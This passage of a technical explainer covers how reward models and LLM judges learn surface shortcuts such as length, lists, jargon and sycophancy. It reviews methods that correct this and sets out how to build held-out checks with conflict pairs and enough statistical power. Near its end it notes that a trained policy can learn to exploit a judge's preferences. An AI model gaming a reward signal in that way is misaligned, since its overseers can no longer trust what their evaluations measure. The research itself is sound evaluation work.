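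Three people judged each pair, and the majority view was the standard. The researchers tested four reward models trained on the Skywork preference data and three prompted judges, including GPT-4o. On average, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of evaluations. For the reward models, the figure was above 50 per cent on jargon and vagueness but about 15 per cent on lists, because people liked lists too.

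Part of this comes from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one response contained a list, annotators had chosen that response 65.5 per cent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 per cent. The reward models seem to have amplified such patterns. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between having more of a trait and being preferred was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

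To correct the reward models, the researchers took training pairs in which neither response showed the trait and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected one. They left the chosen response unchanged, which made each pair a conflict pair. They then fine-tuned the models on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena.

| Trait | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
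| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. Disagreement rose for lists and sycophancy because the models had no excess preference for either trait, but the new pairs still trained against it. Before the correction, the models chose lists about as often as people did and sycophantic answers less often. The new pairs always put the trait in the rejected answer. In the two-feature example, such a pair has s = −1 and q = +1. A model that ignores the surface feature (a = 0, b = 1) would start to penalise it after one step on these pairs, with a falling to −0.27.

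Bharadwaj and colleagues report that average RewardBench scores stayed essentially the same, so there is no sign of a general loss of judgement. But their human comparisons kept the content of the two answers roughly constant, so they don't show whether the corrected models are better at choosing a plain correct answer over an elaborate wrong one. They also don't show whether the models would still favour a list when someone asks for one. Training pairs in which the answer with the trait is preferred because the user requested it would help keep the models responsive to such requests, much like the reversible pairs that Pitis and colleagues built.

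### Reweighting the pairs already in the data

Reweighting multiplies a pair's contribution to the loss, so a pair with a weight of three has the same influence as three copies of it. This is why reweighting only delayed the fault in the two-feature example, where no pair's label went against the surface feature. If those data had included 20 conflict pairs labelled by quality, giving them a weight of three would have had the same effect as the 60 added pairs.

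The weights are hard to choose. In the Skywork sample, the response with a list won about 1.9 times as often as it lost. Giving the pairs where it lost a weight of 1.9 would make lists useless for predicting the label. But people also preferred lists when the content was much the same, so these weights could remove a real preference, just as the added pairs did. Choosing sound weights requires knowing which responses won because of their form and which because of their substance, and the preference label does not record this. Large weights on a small group of pairs also magnify any labelling errors in that group.

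Some methods change the balance between pairs without assigning weights by hand. PRISM, which Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, introduced, does so through the loss. It first scores each response on surface features such as length, variety of vocabulary and sycophancy. The loss for a pair is then

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − λ₁K) + λ₂ · Σ corr(r, feature)².

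K is close to 1 if the two responses have similar surface features and close to 0 if they differ greatly. The chosen response therefore needs a larger lead when the surface features are similar, which gives the pair more influence on training. The effect is small, since even the highest λ₁ that Ye and colleagues used, 0.1, increases the influence of a pair with a lead of 1 by only about 7 per cent, from 0.269 to 0.289. The correlation term is computed over a whole batch and discourages scores that rise or fall with any of the features.

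The table compares PRISM with two other reward models of the same size on RM-Bench. In the benchmark's hard comparisons, the flawed answer has the more elaborate style. The Skywork model is an earlier version of the one discussed above.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 |
| PRISM | 90.6 | 76.3 | 46.9 |

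PRISM's reported overall score of 71.0 is the highest in the paper's comparison, ahead of Skywork's 70.1. But its hard accuracy is below chance and only 0.3 points above Skywork's, and its gap between easy and hard accuracy is slightly wider than Skywork's. The models were also trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

This is surprising because PRISM's scores on the same benchmark have almost no correlation with response length. But a correlation across many prompts can hide a preference for the longer answer within a pair. RM-Bench also varies formatting, which PRISM did not measure.

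PRISM showed little visible loss of performance on ordinary pairs, scoring 87.8 on RewardBench compared with 84.7 for a standard model from the project that assembled PRISM's training data. Penalizing a reward model's correlation with features such as length is still risky, since good answers may be longer for good reasons. The features Ye and colleagues extracted even include a helpfulness score, and a reward model should correlate with helpfulness.

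### Requiring the same score for a paraphrase

A developer can also discourage reliance on wording without listing surface features in advance. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered RewardBench items in 28 ways that should not change which response is better, such as paraphrasing them, adding typing errors and putting both responses in quotation marks. One change exposed a flaw in RewardBench's mathematics items, where the correct response always gives the final answer in a box and the wrong one gives it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats could lower a reward model's accuracy from over 95 to 73 per cent.

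To make a model less sensitive to such changes, they trained it with the loss

(r(y) − s)² + α · (r(y) − r(ỹ))²,

where s is the rating of response y, ỹ is a paraphrase of y, and α is 10. The paraphrase term penalises any difference between the two scores. The training data were rated answers from HelpSteer2, so this was not training on preference pairs. The researchers also trained a model on the same paraphrases as ordinary extra examples, which allows a direct comparison between changing the data and changing the loss.

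| RewardBench items | Standard: original | Standard: altered | Extra examples: original | Extra examples: altered | Paraphrase loss: original | Paraphrase loss: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 93.0 | 80.8 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 67.5 | 54.6 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 79.8 | 72.6 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 85.2 | 67.0 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

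The paraphrase loss did better than the extra examples on altered items in all four categories, but worse on the originals. Compared with standard training, it lowered accuracy on the originals by 1.7 to 5.7 points. Some of that lost accuracy may not have reflected real judgement, if the standard model was relying on cues like the box. This doesn't explain the result on safety, where accuracy fell on both original and altered items. Wu and colleagues suggest that this happened because HelpSteer2 lacks explicit safety examples.

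The model was more useful for choosing answers. When the researchers used it to select the best of 64 responses, or to select responses for further training, judge models preferred the results to the standard model's in up to 59 per cent of comparisons.

When a prompt sets explicit constraints, a paraphrase can drop a required keyword or exceed a word limit, and the loss would still train the model to score it like the original. On such prompts, the method would need paraphrases that meet the constraints.

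### Keeping scores centred on zero

The Bradley-Terry loss places no limit on how extreme the scores become. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, link this to poor generalisation. A reward model computes its score from an internal vector, and they found that the size of the vectors varied more and more between responses as training continued. Their remedy, BT-BSR (Bradley-Terry with batch sum-to-zero regularisation), is the loss

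L = L_BT + λ · (average score of all responses in the batch)².

If four responses score 6, 1, 0 and −1, their average is 1.5 and the penalty is 2.25λ. Scores of 6, 1, −1 and −6 average zero and incur no penalty. The method therefore directly discourages a nonzero average, but not large scores that cancel out.

Hong and colleagues report a gain over the standard loss of more than 5 per cent on complex tasks in RM-Bench. When they used an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained this way to train a policy, the policy's responses became 40 per cent shorter and its AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose by 7 per cent. This suggests that the reward model depended less on length. But the penalty contains no measure of length or quality, so it cannot target a particular shortcut. Separate easy and hard accuracies would better test whether the model depended less on style.

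A similar penalty, used to centre scores on zero, did not prove useful for the image-and-text reward model described in *BaseReward* (2025). The developers also tested length normalisation, which divides a score by the logarithm of the response's length. Length normalisation alone brought no improvement, and they left both methods out of their default training.

### When both answers are correct

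Some preference pairs contain no difference in quality. Suppose a policy writes several answers to a question and all of them are correct. A simple way to create a new pair is to mark the answer with the highest reward score as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected. Training on this pair pushes the reward model to widen the score gap between two correct answers, which it can do only by learning something about their wording or layout.

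Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, propose SAVE, which changes both the data and the loss to avoid this. SAVE compares each answer's score with an anchor, an estimate of the policy's average score on that prompt. Answers above the anchor count as good and those below it as bad, so two correct answers can both count as good. If all the answers fall on the same side, the reward model does not train on their ranking.

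Suppose two correct answers score 2.0 and 1.6, the anchor is 0.5, and a wrong answer falls below it. If the two correct answers formed a preference pair, the Bradley-Terry loss would push the higher score up and the lower score down, each with a force of 0.40. SAVE's loss pushes the lower score up with a force of 0.15 and the higher score down with 0.03, so the gap between them narrows while both stay well above the anchor.

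The training takes place during reinforcement learning, as the policy produces new answers. The reward model judges these answers itself, without new human labels. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, with Qwen3-4B as the policy. JudgeBench tests how well a model judges complex answers. The average covers six benchmarks.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
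|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 93.0 | 80.0 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| More training on fixed pairs | 93.1 | 80.6 | 70.0 | 76.4 |
| Highest- and lowest-scored answers as pairs | 93.3 | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.1 |
| SAVE | 93.9 | 82.3 | 71.4 | 77.3 |

SAVE did best, but these figures only partly support the explanation. Pairing the extremes raised the model's RM-Bench score by 1.4 points, when the score should have fallen if the pairing mainly taught the model about style. A more informative test replaced the learned anchor with each group's actual mean, which cut the overall average to 68.6. The actual mean splits almost every group into good and bad answers, even when all of them are correct.

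SAVE can still reinforce an existing shortcut. If the reward model already overrates long wrong answers, they will score above the anchor and count as good. Early in training, SAVE gives zero weight to answers close to the anchor, then gradually relaxes this rule until every answer is included. Removing the rule lowered the average from 77.3 to 76.6, so this form of reweighting helped a little, but it selects answers by score, not by whether form and substance conflict.

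A policy trained with the improved reward model had a length-corrected win rate of 54.2 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 51.7 per cent for one trained with the original reward model.

### Training the judge to find the right difference

A judge can reach the correct verdict for a bad reason, such as by choosing the accurate answer because it is longer. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier work, including *Outcome Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), that trains judges on the correctness of both their reasons and their verdicts.

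The judge first lists the differences between two responses and marks each as material or immaterial. It then writes a rubric from the material differences, compares the responses on each criterion, and chooses a winner. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them, so the method can at least account for explicit constraints.

A larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, wrote the example judgements. When it wrote the rubrics, it was given the list of differences but not the full responses, which made it harder to invent criteria that favoured a response it already preferred. The researchers kept only the examples whose verdict matched the original preference label. They used supervised fine-tuning to train the judge on 50,000 of these examples, then trained it with GRPO on 5,000 pairs that it had judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts. This selection favours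 hard pairs, but it does not separate conflict pairs from the rest.

The GRPO reward is the verdict score, 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, multiplied by the share of the reference evidence the judge found. If the judge gives a correct verdict and fully matches two of three reference points, the reward is 2/3. Each statement can match only one point, and statements beyond the number of reference points don't count, so a long list of guesses doesn't help.

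| Training of Qwen3-8B | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Correct verdicts without the right evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO on verdicts alone | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO on verdicts and evidence | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1% |

Training with GRPO on verdicts alone raised accuracy on RewardBench but lowered it on RM-Bench, as one would expect if the judge had learned surface cues. On pairs from HelpSteer3, another human preference dataset, verdict-only training also raised accuracy, from 74.5 to 75.1 per cent, but the share of the reference evidence that the judge found fell from 68.3 to 54.1 per cent. The full method raised accuracy to 77.7 per cent and the share of evidence found to 79.6 per cent.

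The evidence scores favour the full method because it was trained on a similar measure, and language models wrote the reference evidence. RM-Bench is a more independent check, but its overall score combines easy and hard comparisons, so the 1.7-point drop under verdict-only training doesn't prove that accuracy fell on conflict pairs in particular.

The method may reduce accuracy on easier material. On RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs, RightDiff scored 89.4, while two other judges built on Qwen3-8B scored 96.5 and 96.6. On the Chat Hard pairs, RightDiff scored 82.6, ahead of the other two at 70.7 and 60.5. RightDiff is also slower than a reward model that only outputs a score, because it writes out its whole analysis before each verdict.

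Chen and colleagues then used the judge's verdicts to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO. The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 36.2 to 42.5 per cent, slightly above the 41.5 per cent it reached with labels from a Skywork reward model. The uncorrected win rate rose more, from 33.5 to 47.1 per cent, so part of that gain probably came from longer answers.

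## How should a held-out check of semantic judgement be built?

A held-out check of semantic judgement should use three sets of response pairs: pairs of equal quality that differ on the surface, pairs with the same surface that differ in quality, and conflict pairs. If the model being checked is a policy, the team should also compare its answers to the same requests with and without constraints. A team can usually detect a three-point fall in accuracy between two checkpoints with 1,000 conflict pairs, but 300 are too few. The check suits both preference training and IF-RLVR because it needs only saved checkpoints. Most of the evidence on how to build such a check comes from tests of finished judge models.

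### Three sets of pairs

Suppose the surface feature is a bulleted list and the request is to explain why bread rises. The last column of the table uses the weights from the two-feature example, a for the surface feature and b for quality.

| Set | Example pair | What decides the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Equal quality | the same explanation as a paragraph and as a list | a |
| Equal surface | two paragraphs of similar length, one of them wrong about yeast | b |
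| Conflict | a correct paragraph and a list that is wrong about yeast | b − a |

Equal-quality pairs have no right answer, so the score is the share of pairs in which the model picks the list. An unbiased model picks the list half the time, or chooses a tie if ties are allowed. Accuracy on equal-surface pairs shows whether the model can still identify the better answer when both have the same form.

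Conflict pairs are the most informative because they are the only pairs where the shortcut and good judgement lead to opposite verdicts. In the two-feature example, accuracy fell only on these pairs.

Accuracy on conflict pairs can fall because a has grown or because b has shrunk, and the other two sets are needed to tell which. A judge can also get every conflict pair right by always rejecting lists, but it would then reject the list in every equal-quality pair, which exposes the bias.

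Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, similarly argue for scoring two abilities separately: keeping a verdict when an edit leaves quality unchanged, and changing it when an edit changes quality. A judge that always gives the same verdict would get a perfect score on the first ability while failing the second completely. The researchers tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. At settings where the judges kept their verdict after 94.5 per cent of edits that left quality unchanged, they changed it after only 31.9 per cent of edits that affected quality, a weakness that averaging the two figures would hide.

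The check should include pairs of answers that differ moderately in quality. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) studied judges that favoured answers with citations even when the content was the same. Telling the judges to ignore citations removed this preference, and they still chose correct answers over wrong ones at least 93 per cent of the time. But the stricter instructions also made them declare ties between a complete answer and one that left out a step of the evidence. A test that only compared right answers with wrong ones would have missed this loss.

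None of the prompts in the three sets should ask for the surface feature. If the user requests a list, a list is part of a good answer, and the pair no longer separates form from substance. A separate set of prompts that request the feature can show whether the model still provides or rewards it.

*RM-Bench* can supply part of the material. Its normal comparisons are equal-surface pairs, and its hard comparisons are conflict pairs. A team could make equal-quality pairs from the three versions of each correct answer, but people would have to confirm that the longer versions don't add anything useful. The benchmark by Wen and colleagues is less suitable because its annotators removed the conflict pairs, in which the response that broke more constraints was better written or formatted.

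Teams can also make conflict pairs by rewriting existing answers. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) starts from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The true answers often contain negations or hedges, while the false ones tend to be plain positive statements. The paper swaps these styles, then uses GPT-5.4 to check that the true answer is still true and the false one still false. It keeps a pair only if GPT-5.4 reports a confidence of at least 0.8.

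### Matching answers from a policy

A policy writes answers instead of choosing between them, so testing it requires a different procedure. The steps below build on the method Yoon and colleagues used on IFBench.

1. Choose a fixed set of requests and write a second version of each that adds a constraint.
2. Have the starting model and every checkpoint answer both versions with the same sampling settings, preferably several times.
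3. Run the programmatic check on the answers to the constrained version.
4. Give judges only the request and an answer, without the constraint, the rubric or the name of the checkpoint, and ask for a quality rating.
5. Compare each checkpoint with the starting model on the same prompts, grouped by whether each model's response passed the check.

If quality falls only when the prompt includes a constraint, training has changed how the model handles constraints. If it falls on the plain requests too, training has done more general damage.

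Grouping by prompt avoids a misleading comparison. Suppose the starting model passes 30 easy prompts with an average quality of 6. After training, the model passes the same 30 prompts with the same average quality, plus 30 harder ones with an average quality of 4. The average quality of all passing answers falls from 6 to 5, but comparing only the prompts that both models passed correctly shows no change. The newly passed prompts need a separate figure because a hard constraint can itself lower quality.

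Judges should not see the rubric because seeing it can reverse their verdict, as it did in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical comparison. A team that uses the judge prompt Yoon and colleagues took from Pyatkin and colleagues should delete the phrase about how well the response "conforms to the constraints", because the judge never sees the constraint.

Direct comparisons provide a second measure. Yoon and colleagues showed a judge two policies' answers in both orders and counted a win only when the judge chose the same answer both times. With W wins, T ties and L losses, the adjusted win rate is

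(W + 0.5·T) / (W + T + L).

Verdicts that change with the order count as ties. For this check, the two policies would be the checkpoint and the starting model.

### Testing the test

A test set can contain clues that its makers did not intend. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for such clues in 2,830 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer met a particular user's needs and the other was designed to avoid them. They trained two simple classifiers to pick the right answer from style alone. One used only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of". The other used five measures, including answer length, sentence length and punctuation.

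The classifiers were right in 61 to 65 per cent of pairs, well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Style therefore carries some information about the label, although Ma and colleagues conclude that it is not a reliable guide to the right answer. On questions about arts and entertainment, the function-word classifier reached 65.0 per cent, outperforming four of the six standard reward models tested, though it had the advantage of training on pairs from the same benchmark.

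They also had a language model paraphrase every response while keeping its meaning. The average accuracy of the six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points, which suggests the models did not depend much on exact wording. But paraphrasing may leave length and layout largely unchanged, so those features need a separate test. A team should also count how many verdicts change. If a tenth of verdicts switch from right to wrong and another tenth from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same although a fifth of the verdicts depended on wording.

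A style classifier should read both responses together, as a judge does. Chen and colleagues found that a predictor using only surface form reproduced 55 to 67 per cent of the labels in five public test sets when it compared paired responses. The predictor did not reveal this problem when it read one response at a time. They also found that RewardBench's attempt to control for length had reversed the length bias. Its makers had required the chosen response to be no longer than the rejected one, so picking the shorter response was right in 59.7 per cent of pairs.

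A style classifier should do no better than chance on equal-surface pairs. It will succeed on conflict pairs by design, because the surface feature always identifies the worse answer. The team should therefore remove that feature from the classifier's inputs and test whether any other features predict the label.

A program that always picks the response with the surface feature can help check the sets. It should find one to pick in every equal-quality pair and get every conflict pair wrong. Any other result points to an error in the sets. A program that always picks the longer response gives a baseline for other test data. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), this rule agreed with 57.1 per cent of human preferences on easy prompts, slightly more than the 56.4 per cent for a trained reward model with 27 billion parameters.

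### Human labels and judge models

People should decide which answer is better, at least when the team builds the sets. Zhao and colleagues wrote 100 pairs with a moderate difference in quality and 100 with a slight one, and intended the answer without citations to be better in every pair. Two annotators both agreed with the intended verdict on 91 of the moderate pairs but on only one of the slight pairs. Without these labels, a judge that sensibly called the slight pairs ties would have seemed to fail.

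Two people should label each pair independently, and a third should settle disagreements. Wen and colleagues kept only the 71.2 per cent of pairs that both annotators accepted. It is reasonable to remove a pair because people disagree about quality, but not because the worse answer looks better. Annotators may prefer long answers too, so they should be instructed to check facts and look for missing content before they choose.

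Language models can help write the pairs, but a model should not check the pairs it wrote. Chen and colleagues used separate model families to write the edits, verify them and act as judges, while people decided whether each edit changed the correct verdict.

Rating a policy's answers at every checkpoint usually requires judge models, since people would be too slow and expensive. The judges should come from several model families, and none should have supplied the training reward. In the medical comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues, all three judges rated the trained policy's overall quality lower than the original model's, but the drop ranged from 0.74 points with Claude Opus 4.6 to 1.39 with Gemini 3 Pro. Using several judges reduces the influence of any one model's preferences, but not of preferences they all share.

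High agreement between judge models and people can be misleading if the pairs are easy. Ma and colleagues report that their judge model agreed with human ratings on 97.5 per cent of pairs. But on a scale from 0 to 1, people rated the chosen answers 0.97 on average and the rejected ones 0.12, so the better answer was usually clear. The judge also saw the user's criteria, which a judge in a held-out check would not see.

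The three sets can reveal a judge's length bias before the team relies on its ratings. A judge that picks the longer answer in 70 per cent of equal-quality pairs will underrate a policy whose answers become shorter during training. Zhao and colleagues found that removing citations before the comparison reduced a bias towards them better than a strict instruction did. They used one model call to remove the citations while keeping the content, and another to compare the cleaned answers. This method chose the better answer in at least 96.5 per cent of the moderate pairs. It works less well for length, because shortening an answer can remove content. The team can instead compare answers of similar length and have people rate a sample of the rest.

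### How many pairs are enough

Two checkpoints should judge the same pairs, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. Only the pairs that exactly one checkpoint gets right then affect the difference in accuracy. If these make up a share p of n pairs, the standard error of the difference is approximately

√(p / n).

If the checkpoints disagree on 10 per cent of pairs, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points with 300 pairs (√(0.10/300)) and 1.0 point with 1,000. A 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors either way.

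| Conflict pairs | Standard error | 95% margin | Chance of detecting a true 3-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.8 points | ±3.6 points | about 38% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 point | ±2.0 points | about 85% |

A three-point fall can therefore be distinguished from noise only with the larger set. If the checkpoints' judgements differ on 20 per cent of pairs, which is more likely when the checkpoints are far apart in training, the margin with 1,000 pairs grows to ±2.8 points. Testing each checkpoint on a different set of 1,000 pairs would widen the margin further, to about ±3.8 points at 75 per cent accuracy.

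These numbers apply to each set separately, so 1,000 pairs divided among three sets are not enough. Existing benchmarks can be small for this purpose. Miao and colleagues put RM-Bench at about 1,330 prompts, but the RightDiff paper by Chen and colleagues counts only 129 in the chat section. At 10 per cent disagreement, the margin for that section is about ±5.5 points. Each prompt provides three hard comparisons, but these reuse the same two answers in different styles, so they add less information than three separate prompts would.

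The same calculation casts some doubt on the paraphrase test in *Personalized RewardBench*. Ma and colleagues called the largest change, 2.1 points, statistically flat because it was smaller than the 3-point margin on a single accuracy score. But each model judged the same 2,830 pairs before and after paraphrasing. If a tenth of the outcomes changed, the standard error of the difference would be 0.6 points, so a 2.1-point shift would probably be real, though small.

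The standard error of a policy's mean change in rating is the standard deviation of the changes divided by √n, where n is the number of prompts. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 2 points out of ten, 300 prompts give a standard error of 0.12, which is small enough to detect the average fall of 1.5 points under IF-RLVR. A group of 50 newly passed prompts would have a standard error of 0.28, so detecting smaller losses in such groups requires more prompts. These standard errors don't include variation between training runs, which can only be measured by repeating the runs.

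### Choosing a checkpoint

A simple rule is to reject any checkpoint that may have lost too much judgement, then choose the remaining one with the best score on the trained feature. The team should set the largest acceptable loss before training begins. For example, it might accept a loss of up to 3 points on conflict pairs and reject any checkpoint whose 95 per cent interval includes a larger loss. The scores below are illustrative and assume 1,000 pairs and 10 per cent disagreement with the starting model.

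| Step | Accuracy on the trained feature | Change on conflict pairs | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | +0.5 | −1.5 to +2.5 | keep |
| 200 | 84% | −0.5 | −2.5 to +1.5 | choose |
| 300 | 89% | −2.0 | −4.0 to 0.0 | reject |
| 400 | 92% | −6.0 | −8.0 to −4.0 | reject |

The checkpoint at step 300 may not have lost anything, but the test can't rule out a loss of 4 points. A more lenient rule that rejected only clear drops would accept it, and would accept a greater number of damaged checkpoints if the test were smaller. With 300 pairs, the stricter rule would reject even a checkpoint that showed no change, so the team would need more pairs. For a policy, the team measures constraint satisfaction and response quality instead of the two accuracies. If every checkpoint fails, the team keeps the starting model.

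*Turbo Harness* (2026), a study of coding agents, used a similar rule. One model's validation pass rate peaked at 52.5 per cent at step 60, but its choices had become far less varied, a sign of collapse. The researchers excluded that checkpoint and chose step 10, which had a pass rate of 49.5 per cent.

The quality measure must differ from the training reward. *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, selects checkpoints by their training reward on new questions. This guards against memorised questions but cannot reveal a flaw in the reward itself. Even a separate check may lead to stopping training too late if it shares the training rubric. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weaker judge, the panel applied the training rubrics, and its score levelled off between steps 250 and 350, after the HealthBench score had peaked.

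Developers could report both curves, but Yoon and colleagues write that several reports on frontier models give only IFBench's constraint score. *Paritok-4B* (2026) is more open, though it covers a different task, shortening the context given to coding agents. It publishes results for successive checkpoints on 100 held-out items and acknowledges that these results favour step 2,200. The developers released step 2,000 instead because it was the only checkpoint to pass all four of their tests on real work.

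### How a held-out check wears out

Each time a team uses the check to make a choice, the chosen model becomes slightly better suited to that particular check. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent random error of 1 point, the best score will be about 1.9 points too high on average. Checkpoints from one run tend to make similar errors, so the real effect is smaller. But if the team changes its data or reward to improve the score and trains again, the check is guiding training, even though no gradient comes from it.

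Studies of ordinary benchmarks suggest this happens slowly. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) used 36,000 trained models to measure the effect of choosing training settings on test data. The practice inflated scores in all 40 combinations of model design and benchmark, but the effect was within the normal variation between runs and never changed which model ranked first. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers built new test sets for old benchmarks. Models scored lower on the new sets, but improvements on the old ones largely carried over.

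A semantic check may become unreliable faster than the benchmarks. The 36,000 models came from random searches, whereas a team studies its policy's failures on the check and designs the next run to fix them. The benchmarks also had fixed answers, while a semantic check relies on judges whose preferences training can exploit. New prompts correct for overfitting to the old ones, but if the policy has learned to exploit the judge's preferences, the check needs a different judge or human ratings.

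A held-out check becomes less reliable as a team uses it to make development decisions, but keeping two versions can slow this. The team uses the working version to choose checkpoints and records each use. It keeps the other version sealed until a release, then scores the chosen model once, using new prompts, judge models from a family not used in development, and some human ratings. If successive models improve on the working version but not on the sealed one, the working version is no longer reliable and the team should replace it. Once the sealed version has influenced a decision about further training, it becomes a working version, and the next release needs a new sealed version.
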